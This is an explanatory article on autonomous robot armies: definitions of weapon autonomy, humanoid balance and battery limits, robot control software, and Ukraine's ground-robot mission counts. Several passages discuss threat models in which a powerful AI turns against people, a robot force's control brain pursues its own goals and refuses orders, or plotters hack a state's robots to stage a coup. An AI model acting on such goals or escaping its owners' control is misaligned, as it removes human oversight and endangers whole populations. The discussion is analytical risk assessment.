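# Autonomous robot armies and how a state or company could contain one

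## What a machine army is, and the argument that it could not be stopped

A machine army is an armed force in which robots directed by artificial intelligence (AI) do the fighting. In the scenario that worries people, factories would build millions of strong, well-balanced robots that walk, drive or fly into battle under AI control, with no human operators. Other machines would mine the ore, make the parts, repair damaged robots and build new ones. The robots would not fear shellfire or hesitate before a crowd with its hands raised. They would keep fighting until they had carried out their orders, and it is unclear who could stop them.

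In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagined a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, each run by powerful AI and all coordinated by a still stronger AI. He thinks it "could be an unbeatable army", able to defeat any military in the world and also to follow every citizen around in its own country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, focuses mainly on the domestic risk that robots that fully replace soldiers could obey a single person. Both the essay and the report describe machines far more capable than those available when they were written.

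### The terms

The definition ranges from a partial machine army, in which robots fight while people still drive the trucks, change the batteries and run the factories, to a full one, in which machines also do the supply and repair. Either could use flying drones, uncrewed ground vehicles (wheeled, tracked or legged land robots, driven remotely or steering themselves), humanoids (robots of roughly human size with two legs and two arms), or a mixture. Governments are already organising for the partial version. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the United States wants a single headquarters for its military's scattered drone efforts in initial operation by 1 October 2027.

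The control brain is the AI software that turns goals and sensor readings into movement and action. It can run on the robot or control it by radio. The difference matters in war because an enemy can jam the radio.

Autonomy is how much a machine decides without a person. It should be described separately for moving, choosing targets and firing, because a weapon can have a lot of one kind and little of another. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 guide to the vocabulary from Just Security, gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone raid on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their own flight path after losing the radio signal, and they detonated on impact without a further command.

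There are three possible arrangements for the attack itself: a person approves each attack, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can intervene, or no person is involved once the machine is switched on. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American military, calls these semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous. By its definition, an autonomous weapon is one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no further action from an operator. Academics tend to describe a person who approves attacks as "in the loop" and one who watches as "on the loop."

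The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group of targets that an operator has chosen. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm at a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the directive leaves open whether the swarm may now attack them one at a time. The same machine can also fall under different categories depending on how its owner runs it. The Altius drone, from the American arms company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril markets it with an operator on the loop, but in 2023 the company's chief executive described a person making the final decision on each attack. An owner who requires human approval this year could drop the requirement next year and keep the same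 robots.

Governments have not agreed on any of this. International forums have no common definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum required the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. As of November 2026, countries at the UN talks had agreed to continue negotiating, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

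Containing a machine army can mean that its owner can command and stop it, that others can limit its growth, or that others can defeat it. An army can be contained in one sense but not another, so anyone who calls one "unstoppable" should specify who is trying to stop it. A dictator's drone swarm might halt on his order and still be too strong for any neighbour to defeat. A robot unit that ignores its recall signal is out of its owner's control, but an ordinary artillery battery might quickly destroy it.

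### What the scenario is not

People most often mistake remotely piloted drones for a machine army. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a fight north of Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine, in which three aerial drones and two ground vehicles killed a five-man Russian squad without any Ukrainian infantry taking part. People were operating all five machines, though to the squad they must have looked very like a machine army. A human operator can refuse, hesitate or fall asleep, and a machine that depends on one is also likely to fail if it loses its link to them.

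A single autonomous weapon also differs from a machine army. Israel's Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars, has arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon since the early 1990s. Russia's V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and strike targets even when jamming has cut it off from its operator. Weapons like these may fire with complete autonomy, but they cannot hold a village, fetch their own fuel or build their successors, and people still decide where and when to launch them.

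A hostile AI could do enormous damage without owning any robots. Amodei asks readers to picture powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If that country turned against people, it might get humans to do its bidding. Failing that, according to a summary by Fortune (2026), it could build an army of robots or take over infrastructure and devices that are already online. A machine army can also be dangerous without a hostile AI, since an obedient control brain and a bad commander are enough. This is why Forethought can treat the danger of a coup as real whether or not developers succeed in giving AI the goals they intend.

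By these distinctions, nothing that exists in December 2026 matches the full scenario. Ukraine has thousands of ground robots, but people mostly drive them remotely. *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots* (Amir, 2026) counts more than 66,000 missions by these robots in the year to mid-July. Humanoid robots are in trials, and no robot force builds its own machines.

### The argument

The case for thinking that people could not stop a machine army has five premises.

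1. Factories can make bodies fit for a soldier's work in large numbers.
2. AI can direct those bodies without people.
3. Machines can build the machines, so the force replaces its losses without people.
4. The force does not fear loss, so threats and casualties do not stop it.
5. The force has no empathy, so it does not refuse orders.

Conclusion: people could not stop it, and "people" includes the state or company that built it.

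Each premise has serious backers, though not always the same ones. Some firms are trying to make the premise about bodies true. Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder of Foundation, told The Independent (Uganda) (2026) that the company's Phantom humanoid, which is being tested with the US military in mind, should wield "any kind of weapon that a human can." Any robot body that can do the work, humanoid or not, would satisfy the premise if factories can make enough of them.

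The most careful defence of the next two steps is an economic argument that does not initially involve an army. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes that AI can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost, which is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system that could do every job people now do remotely would have to master real-time control and spatial reasoning, so Binder infers that it could also operate a robot. Binder then used the US government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the labour and the output went back into more capacity. Output would double in about a year, or somewhat under two years with construction delays included.

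How much outside help such a system needs depends on its closure, the share of its own parts, materials and work that it can supply for itself. Binder allows for incomplete closure. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to the twentieth. If output doubles yearly, a country two years ahead of its rival has four times the rival's production, and it needs "ever fewer soldiers" to use what it makes. This result rests on a large assumption and applies to a whole national economy, so it does not show that a force in the field could rebuild itself from what it carries.

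A robot does not fear destruction, and its owner has less to grieve over when it is lost. A speaker in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* says that machines already at the front need no food or water, and that nobody has to feel for them: "It's a hunk of iron sent to do the job." Human forces have a break point, a level of loss at which they stop, withdraw or surrender. The fourth premise amounts to the claim that a machine army has no break point, or reaches it only when the last robot is lost. An owner might program robots to pull back to save expensive equipment, but the owner would have chosen that break point and could delete it.

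The argument about empathy is that soldiers' consciences have always restrained their rulers. Amodei argues that today's autocracies can be only so repressive because they need humans to carry out their orders, and humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Business Today (2026) reported his warning that, without those humans, a single leader could in theory control 10 million drones. Forethought calls the extreme case "singular loyalty", in which an AI system openly obeys one person or small group over laws and institutions.

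But software that feels nothing might still refuse an order, in the sense of declining to carry it out because it judges the order unlawful or wrong, if its developers trained it to. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. Whether a machine army would refuse to carry out a massacre seems to depend less on whether it has feelings than on who decided what it should obey.

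An army that never refuses an order will also obey an order to halt, so the fifth premise, taken alone, makes the force easier for its owner to stop. To conclude that the builder has lost control, the argument needs an explanation of how that happens. An intruder may have captured the command link. The control brain may have come to pursue its own goals, but then it is refusing orders and the premise is false as stated. Or control may rest with only part of the state, so that the ruler can stop the robots at any time but the courts, the parliament and the generals cannot.

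### The premise that goes unstated

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The argument needs an unstated sixth premise, that the only way to stop an army is to act on its soldiers' minds rather than on its energy, parts, radio links or commanders. Nobody can terrify robots that lack fear and empathy, exhaust their patience or talk them into going home, but the robots still can't fight with flat batteries.

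The sixth premise looks doubtful. Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, counts power supply, communications and electronic warfare among the fundamental obstacles to keeping robots going at the front, and courage has no bearing on any of them. Robot armies may also be much more vulnerable than human armies to common failure, in which one fault, break-in or bad order affects every machine at once, because ten thousand robots may well share software. Forethought lists hacking into a state's own military robots as a possible route to a coup. If plotters could get in that way, people who wanted to switch the robots off perhaps could too.

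A machine army that could build its own replacements would be harder to stop by destroying machines, but the factories, mines and power stations it relied on would be large, fixed targets. They would also take time to expand. When Binder modelled a realistic build-out from today's economy, electricity generation took about four years to double for the first time.

The argument's most awkward omission is the army's commanders. Nuclear deterrence threatens the people who give the orders and the country they live in, so an attacker whose soldiers are all robots has as much to fear from it as any other. Amodei considers this objection but still worries that powerful AI might find ways to locate and strike nuclear submarines, influence the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He grants that all of this may prove infeasible, but thinks the stakes are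 too high to count on that.

He answers the objection that drones can fight drones by saying this defence will work only for a side with comparably powerful AI, so everything depends on the balance of power in AI.

Neither reply mentions fear or empathy. Amodei has in effect replaced the sixth premise with the claim that one side's AI far outclasses everyone else's. This is a better premise, since superior AI could affect batteries, factories and radio links as well as minds. But it might be false in a given year, and two well-matched powers could presumably hold off each other's machines. Amodei expects that even with such a balance, each state could repress its own population and be very hard to overthrow, because the population would have no powerful AI to defend itself with.

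## The body: strength, balance and endurance

The first premise is that factories can mass-produce robot bodies fit for a soldier's work. A soldier carries 30 kilograms or more over rough ground, climbs stairs, opens doors, reloads a weapon in the dark and does it all again the next day. A robot that replaces a soldier therefore needs strength, balance and endurance.

Humanoid robots have recently become very fast. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in under nine seconds, more than half a second faster than Usain Bolt's record (Walia, *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*, 2026). Robots also stumbled at the games, and spectators cheered when they did (Baptista, *From dance floor to war*, 2026). A running track is flat and dry, so these results don't show how well a humanoid would move over rough or wet ground, or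 under fire.

### How a two-legged robot stays upright

A standing humanoid is an upside-down pendulum. Most of its weight sits nearly a metre above two small feet, and any lean tends to grow. For small leans, the body's sideways or forward acceleration is roughly

acceleration = (g / h) × (x − p)

where g is gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), h is the height of the robot's centre of mass, x is the horizontal position of that centre, and p is the point under the foot where the ground effectively pushes back. If h is 0.9 metres, an uncorrected lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.3 seconds. The robot therefore has a few tenths of a second to do something about it.

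The robot can press down with its toes or heel, which moves p beyond x so that the ground pushes the body back. But p cannot leave the foot, so this only works against small disturbances. After a bigger shove, the robot has to step to about x + v√(h/g), where v is the body's speed. Engineers call this place the capture point. If a shove sets the body moving at 1 metre per second, the capture point is 30 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass. If the robot gets a foot there in time, it can come to rest. If a wall is in the way or the foot slides, it must keep stepping or fall.

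To find these points, the robot has to measure itself. Gyroscopes and accelerometers in the torso track its tilt and rotation, and a sensor in each joint measures the angle. Force sensors in the feet, or the currents in the leg motors, show how hard each foot is pressing. From all this the software picks a target angle for every joint, often about 50 times a second. A faster loop then corrects the torque, or turning force, at each joint several hundred times a second or more:

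torque = k₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − k₂ × joint speed

The first term works like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second works like a damper that stops it from swinging past. Engineers tune k₁ and k₂ to set the joint's stiffness and damping.

Engineers used to write the rules for choosing target angles by hand, but now they mostly let a neural network learn them by trial and error in simulation. Thousands of simulated robots practise at once. Each earns points for moving at the requested speed and loses points for falling, jerking about or wasting energy, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to favour choices that scored well. Simulated floors and motors never quite match real ones, so engineers vary the friction, body weight, motor strength and sensor delay between copies, and shove the copies at random. A network that works across the whole range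 will probably work on the real robot too, and engineers then load it onto the hardware to test it.

This training can only prepare a robot for conditions the simulator represents reasonably well. Flat floors are easy to simulate, but wet clay that clings to a foot and bricks that roll under it are much harder. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots* contrasts the level floors of factories with the mud, rubble and shell craters a robot must cross in battle.

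### What motors, gearboxes and batteries limit

A robot can keep its balance only if its joints can produce the torque its software requests. Foundation's Phantom MK-1 weighs about 80 kilograms, can carry 20 and has actuators (units that combine a motor and a gearbox) with a peak torque of 160 newton-metres, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*. If the robot stands on one foot and has to push against the ground 10 centimetres in front of its ankle, the ankle needs 80 × 9.8 × 0.1, or about 78 newton-metres, and about 98 with a full load. If the ankle has one of the strongest actuators, that leaves about 82 newton-metres for recovering from a shove without a load and 62 with a full one.

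Heat limits how much torque a motor can sustain. Torque rises with the current, but the heat in the motor's windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. A robot can therefore hold its peak torque only for a moment.

Small electric motors also spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force, so designers add a reducer, a gearbox that trades speed for torque. A ten-to-one reducer gives nearly ten times the torque at a tenth of the speed. It also makes the joint behave as if the motor's spinning part had a hundred times its real inertia, so the joint resists turning when a foot hits the ground, and the gear teeth take the shock. The Phantom uses cycloidal reducers, in which a lobed disc rolls inside a ring of pins and spreads the load over many of them. Alex, a humanoid from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, uses quasi-direct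 drive, a powerful motor with very little gearing. TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) describes Alex's joints as highly backdriveable, meaning an outside force can easily turn them. They can give a little on landing, but with less gearing the motor needs more current to hold up the same weight.

The battery limits how long any of this can last:

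endurance = battery energy / average power

The Californian company Figure AI says its Figure 03, a humanoid of about 61 kilograms, runs for about five hours on a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery, which means it uses an average of 460 watts. If, for illustration, the computers and sensors use 150 watts, the motors use the other 310. Carrying a 20-kilogram load increases the total weight by a third. If the motors' power rises in proportion to the weight, the robot uses about 560 watts and runs for 4.1 hours. If most of the motors' power is lost as heat in producing the torque that holds the robot and its load up, the motors' power rises with the square of the weight. The robot then uses about 700 watts and runs for 3.3 hours.

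A second battery would extend the robot's running time to about nine hours, on the same assumptions and if power use rises in proportion to weight. But it would weigh roughly 10 kilograms, which is half of what the robot can carry.

Alex runs for less time. Its designers built it to run for at least two hours, move at 1.5 metres per second or more and handle loads of 15 kilograms, according to 이 (2026), in *장병 대신 위험 임무…美 육군 '로봇 병사' 시험*. At the minimum speed and running time, it would cover just under 11 kilometres, enough to walk to a position about five kilometres away and return, with little time to work there.

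A humanoid also uses energy when it stands still, because its motors have to hold its knees and hips in place. A tracked vehicle can switch off its drive motors and wait. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* describes a Ukrainian ground robot that held a fighting position for more than a month, shielding the infantry from repeated attacks. At five hours a charge, a humanoid that stood guard for 30 days would need 144 charges, though it would need fewer if it could lie down.

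### What armies have tried so far

Foundation runs perhaps the best-publicised programme. It holds research contracts worth $24 million from the US Army, Navy and Air Force, which want to know whether humanoids could breach enemy positions. In February 2026 the company sent two of its Phantom humanoids to Ukraine, where they carried supplies and did reconnaissance. According to The Next Web, they worked in a support role, and no humanoid had yet fired a weapon in a conflict.

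Foundation's production targets are 40 robots in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 50,000 by the end of 2027. The 2026 target is 250 times the 2025 figure, which comes from The Next Web, and the company had raised only about $21 million. Its founder, Sankaet Pathak, told Semafor that he wanted to "validate this year and scale next year", which is hard to reconcile with building 10,000 robots in 2026. In 2024 the company's fundraising material claimed a $300 million order from General Motors. General Motors denied it, and LeBlanc, the co-founder, said he was embarrassed that the material existed.

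China has far more industry to draw on, with about 95% of the world's humanoid shipments in 2025. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, academic studies, patents and other records. They show military institutions testing humanoids against battlefield requirements and trying to buy robots and the technology to train them. He found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational unit, and he writes that the robots use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

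One of the studies gives a good idea of what Chinese planners have in mind. In August 2025, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology modelled an assault on a building by two teams with six robots between them. The robots, which could be humanoids, robot dogs or vehicles, clear the building room by room alongside human troops. The researchers expected the equipment to be available in five to ten years. They did not specify what weapons the robots would carry or how the robots would deal with civilians.

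On 3 December 2026 Chinese state television showed a human-sized combat robot from Norinco, a state-owned arms company. Noude's *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots* (2026) reports that it crawled, placed a dummy demolition charge and guided three four-legged robots. Developers have built prototypes for engineering, chemical defence and reconnaissance, but it is unknown whether any combat unit has received one, according to 박's *포복하고 늑대로봇과 협업"...中, 휴머노이드 병사 공개* (2026). Global Times' *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026) says a human operator can remotely control the movements of an earlier Norinco humanoid, the Fuxi, in real time. Crawling is a useful skill for a humanoid because it removes the risk of falling over. Footage from a weapons range is weak evidence of how the robot would cope with mud and shellfire.

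The US Army surveyed the market with a competition called xTechHumanoid. It drew 103 proposals, and nine of the ten finalists demonstrated their technology at the Quantico marine base in Virginia on 9 and 10 September 2026, according to 商傳媒's *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索* (2026). The rules had room for two complete robots among the winners, according to Hepburn's *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (2025). Of the five winners the Army named, only Alex was a complete robot. The others were two power systems, a set of fingertip touch sensors and command software.

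The sums are small. The prize for a winning robot was $75,000, and follow-on contracts total up to $1.25 million, enough to buy about eight Phantoms. The group that ran the competition with the Army plans to work next on the power and energy limits that could keep humanoids and other robots out of the field. That plan and the two prizes for power systems suggest that the Army sees endurance as a more pressing problem than balance.

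Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, has set the tightest deadline. In September he launched an initiative called the Army of Robots and asked for the first "confirmed battlefield result using a humanoid robot" within six months, or by about March 2027, Parakilas reports. The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'* says the aim is for a humanoid to kill a Russian soldier. Fedorov also wants robots to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). This second goal does not require a humanoid, and robots had apparently achieved it by April, to judge by the title of RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026).

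Fedorov has modest jobs in mind for the first humanoids. They would launch drones, reload a machine gun and change the batteries in remote sensors, according to *На Украине собрались строить роботов для замены пехоты* (Есина, 2026), an article in a Russian state newspaper. He estimates that each robot would cost $40,000 to $70,000, falling to between $10,000 and $20,000 in mass production. A machine that reloads guns needs good hands and an hour or two of power, and it can do most of its work standing in one place. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine's official grant programme for combat humanoids also lets developers start with simpler platforms and add functions later.

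### Legs against wheels, tracks and wings

Humanoids have to compete with machines that armies already buy. The prices below for four-legged robots and aerial drones are rough market figures and vary widely by model.

| Body | Cost | Profile | Falls | Stairs | Human tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | $150,000 for a Phantom (The Next Web) | As tall as a person, unless it crawls | Has to balance all the time | Yes | Yes, as far as its hands allow |
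| Wheeled or tracked | About $20,000 for a Ukrainian demining vehicle (Modern War Institute) | Usually low | Stable when still, but can tip over or get stuck | Some tracked models | Needs special mounts |
| Four-legged | A few thousand dollars to $75,000 or more | About knee to waist height | Falls less often, and from lower down | Yes | A few, with an added arm |
| Small aerial drone | Several hundred dollars for a simple attack drone | Small, but exposed and noisy in the air | Rough ground doesn't matter | Flies over them | No |

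Parakilas argues that wheeled and tracked robots keep major advantages over humanoids in simplicity, cost and profile, and perhaps in survivability. Alex has 29 joints, and the failure of one in a leg could make it fall, whereas a basic tracked carrier can drive and steer with two motors. An upright humanoid is also visible from far away, as is a standing soldier, which is one reason soldiers lie down under fire.

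Ground vehicles can carry far more than a Phantom. ArmyInform's *The architecture of the future battlefield* (2025) describes a tracked Termit robot that covered more than 300 kilometres in one brigade's service and moved over 2.5 tonnes of cargo. A Phantom carries 20 kilograms at a time, so it would need more than 125 trips to move the same amount. The same brigade's DODGER, a low armoured vehicle, can deliver a quarter of a tonne under fire in one trip. Most of the demand at the front is for this kind of work. The Strategist's *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026) reports that Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 10,000 missions in April 2026, mostly logistics.

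The Ukrainian army, which has more experience with ground robots than almost anyone, calls humanoids heavy, expensive and prone to falling over, according to BBC Science Focus' *These terrifying robots could be the future of war*. In the same article, Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says four-legged robots are much more likely to reach the front. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Baptista that four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots would generally be cheaper for reconnaissance and supply and easier to deploy in large numbers.

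The makers reply that the world was built for people. Politis' *Robot Soldiers?* describes the appeal of a human-shaped robot that could climb stairs, open doors and use tools without changes to the building or the equipment. Similarly, LeBlanc wants the Phantom to use any weapon a human can, which would let an army give it existing rifles instead of designing special mounts for them. Chou partly agrees. She thinks humanoids could be useful in buildings, tunnels and ships if their balance, perception and endurance improve.

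This is a good argument for a robot that must do many different jobs in places nobody has prepared, but not for one that does a single job ten thousand times a month, because a purpose-built machine will nearly always do that job more cheaply. Foundation says that the next Phantom will be waterproof, have larger batteries and carry about 80 kilograms, four times as much as the MK-1. If it does, and the price falls as far as Fedorov hopes, much of the objection about cost would go away, but the objections about height and falling would remain.

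According to The Next Web, LeBlanc has also said that there is "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers." There may be, but that isn't a reason to choose humanoids, because a tracked gun carrier keeps a soldier out of danger just as well.

### Whether the argument needs human-shaped bodies

No single machine has to do everything a soldier does, because an army can divide the work among several kinds. Drones can scout and strike, tracked vehicles can haul ammunition and hold a trench line with a machine gun, and four-legged robots can climb stairs.

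For now the premise is only partly true. Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and hold ground in ways that machines cannot, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. The robot that kept its position for a month had a narrower job than holding a village, because it only had to stop an enemy from crossing a field. In a village, someone also has to search the cellars and deal with prisoners. Better bodies alone won't let robots do this work, because they would also have to understand what they found in the cellars.

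A human shape may be more useful to robots behind the front than on it. People now reload robots' guns and change their batteries, but a full machine army would have to do these jobs itself. The humanoid in Norinco's film was working alongside four-legged robots, and Fedorov's first humanoids would look after guns, drones and sensors. If humanoids turn out badly, a partial machine army would lose little, because people could keep doing these jobs. A full one could also manage without two-legged robots, but its builders would need time to design other machines, such as automatic battery-changing stations, or to redesign equipment so that a simple robot arm could service it.

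## The control brain: how much the machines decide for themselves

The second premise is that AI can direct the robots without people. A very large machine army would depend on this. Keeping a million robots working around the clock by remote control would take about 4.2 million drivers on 40-hour weeks, roughly twice as many people as serve in the largest armed forces today. Bidochko (2026) writes in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that each additional drone in Ukraine generally still needs another operator.

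### From an order to a movement

Many of the leading robot-control systems have two layers. The slower layer, the planner, is a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text and is similar to the models behind chatbots. It uses the camera images and the instruction to choose a course of action. The faster layer, the action model, turns each step into movements.

Suppose an officer tells a robot to take a box of ammunition down to a cellar. The planner might split this into walking to the box, gripping it, opening the cellar door and going down the stairs. To open the door, the action model uses the newest camera images to produce perhaps the next second of movement, as 50 sets of target joint angles. Joint and balance control then carry out the movement. The action model starts on the next second of movement before the current one ends. The planner checks the camera images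 and, once the door is open, moves on to the stairs. If the door is stuck, the planner has to detect this and choose a different action.

Large models are slow, and a robot may keep moving while they run. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a planner that writes its plan one small piece at a time and needs 57 passes through the model to finish. If each pass took 20 milliseconds, a robot walking at 1.5 metres per second would cover 1.7 metres before the plan was ready. Writing the plan in blocks instead took at most eight passes, which would cut the distance to at most 24 centimetres. On a real two-armed robot, this made planning 8.7 times faster. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, published a method in 2025 that keeps a robot's movements quick and precise even when a large model's output arrives late.

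The same experiments suggested that the action model made little use of the plan it was given. When the researchers erased the endpoints of the planned path before the model received it, the robots succeeded almost as often, apparently because the model was relying on the camera images and its training. This is harmless when the scene allows only one sensible action. But the orders "fire" and "hold fire" can come with identical camera images, and a robot soldier that relied on the images alone would do whatever its training examples had done, regardless of the order. The researchers changed the training to discourage this shortcut and gave the plan more influence over the action model. Success on the longest simulated tasks rose from 91.0% to 96.2%.

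### What robot models manage on unfamiliar tasks

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes a system, released in July 2026, that controls a humanoid from feet to fingertips and lets two robots split a job. Its results depend heavily on the hand. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a review of DeepMind's published figures, reports that a two-fingered gripper managed precise insertion 89.6% of the time. A five-fingered hand succeeded 40% of the time with a ziplock bag and 36% of the time at screwing in a light bulb. Screwing in a bulb is hard because the hand must keep the thread aligned while it turns, and clearing a jammed rifle is probably more like that than like the insertion task.

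A soldier's job also contains many steps. If a job has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and one failure ends the job, then

chance of finishing = pⁿ

At a success rate of 89.6% per step, a robot would finish a 20-step job about 11% of the time. To finish 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of 99.5% per step. One independent second attempt at each step would raise the 11% to about 80%. The planner has to notice that a step has failed before the robot can retry it, so a good planner is very useful even if the robot's hands stay clumsy. Some steps, such as handling a live grenade, don't allow a second attempt.

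Google DeepMind (2026) also measures how well the planner predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Asking for help is sensible in a warehouse, but a robot at the front line might have nobody within radio range.

Physical Intelligence has concentrated on tasks its robots have not seen before. *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company's model can combine skills from different tasks. The model used unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry data. In an early experiment with an air fryer, according to BusinessGhana, the robot's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after the researchers spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task. Sergey Levine, a co-founder, said in the same article that nobody could simply tell the robot to make toast, but it could do the job if someone talked it through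 the steps.

The robot in the air fryer test evidently already had the skill, so better planners might get much more out of existing action models, and one good set of instructions would work for every robot. But an assault team that meets an unfamiliar barricade doesn't have half an hour to work out the right instructions.

Civilian robots also have an easier rule to follow around people. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planner in DeepMind's system stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. A combat robot would have to detect people just as reliably, but it could hardly stop for all of them. It would have to distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and a soldier who is still fighting from one who is surrendering.

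### On the robot or in a data centre

Distance alone adds little delay. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so it can reach a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and return in ten milliseconds. Radio relays, video compression and the model usually add much more. If the total is half a second, a ground vehicle at 15 kilometres per hour moves about two metres before it can react. A supply robot on an open track can tolerate that delay, but a humanoid that has slipped will already be falling. Balance and joint control therefore have to run on the robot, and designers can choose to run only the planner and perhaps the action model elsewhere.

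A remote brain also needs a working link. Bidochko reports that many early Ukrainian ground robots were designed for a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through ground that Russian drones watch. Units switch between radio, Starlink satellites, fibre-optic cable and relay drones. Jamming can block radio, and since mid-2026 Russia has fielded equipment that floods the frequencies Starlink terminals use. A cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the robot's range, and RAND points out that a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut it.

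Even without jamming, the picture from a robot's cameras may be poor. Starlink terminals sometimes deliver as little as 10 megabits per second, according to Jorge Rivero, writing for the Modern War Institute. Rivero drove a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013 and once spent nearly 40 minutes inching it down a shallow ravine, switching between four grainy cameras to work out what the tracks were about to hit. Replacing the driver with an AI in a data centre would save labour, but the AI would get the same grainy pictures over the same link, which could still be jammed.

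An on-board brain can keep working when the link fails, but it has to run on a computer the robot can carry, cool and power. This is now possible for models of a useful size. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 has four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), plus 860 million for the part that produces movement. At two bytes each, they take up about 10 gigabytes. DeepMind offers selected testers a version of its model that runs on the robot, and Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it learns to control new kinds of robot faster than the previous version. The strongest AI models are far larger and need racks of data-centre chips, so a robot that relies on its on-board brain will usually be less capable than one with a good connection.

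A robot with an onboard brain also needs to send and receive much less data over its link. A commander can send "go to point 14 and wait" in a few dozen bytes, which may get through when video cannot.

The biggest difference between software and soldiers is that software can be copied. An army needs months to train each recruit, but it can load 10 gigabytes of software onto a robot in about 80 seconds over a fast cable, or in a little over two hours over a bad Starlink link. It could copy a tactic that works in one sector to the whole force by the next morning, but a fault could spread just as quickly. Robots controlled from a data centre are even easier to update, because one change there affects every robot, but an enemy can stop them all by cutting off the data centre.

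### What people and machines do in Ukraine

Ukraine publishes monthly counts of supply and evacuation missions by ground robots. The counts in the table come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026). The figure for September and October is the January to November total of 203,019 missions minus the counts for the other months. Each daily average is the total divided by the number of days.

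| Month in 2026 | Supply and evacuation missions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| June | 16,664 | 555 |
| July | 19,940 | 643 |
| August | 25,143 | 811 |
| September and October together | about 59,900 | about 980 |
| November | 31,769 | 1,059 |

From January to August the monthly number doubled about every four months. Growth then slowed between August and November to a rate that would double the number in about nine months. Units earn points for completed missions and can exchange them for equipment, which gives them a reason to log every trip, though specialists from a government defence-technology body check the results.

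The counts leave out combat. Bidochko reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion for ground robots, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat. If the same ratio held across the army, the November figure would imply about 670 combat missions. The true number may well be lower, because this brigade has been unusually keen to fight with robots. One of its companies had carried out more than 100 attacks with them by April, according to the South China Morning Post. A co-founder of Tencore, a leading manufacturer, said in July that very few of its vehicles were in combat roles but that combat missions were increasing every month (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*).

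Deccan Herald gives a much higher figure, saying the ministry counted more than 9,000 missions in March by robots with explosives, machine guns or other weapons. But the ministry's own count of supply and evacuation missions that month is 9,072, so the newspaper probably mistook those for attacks.

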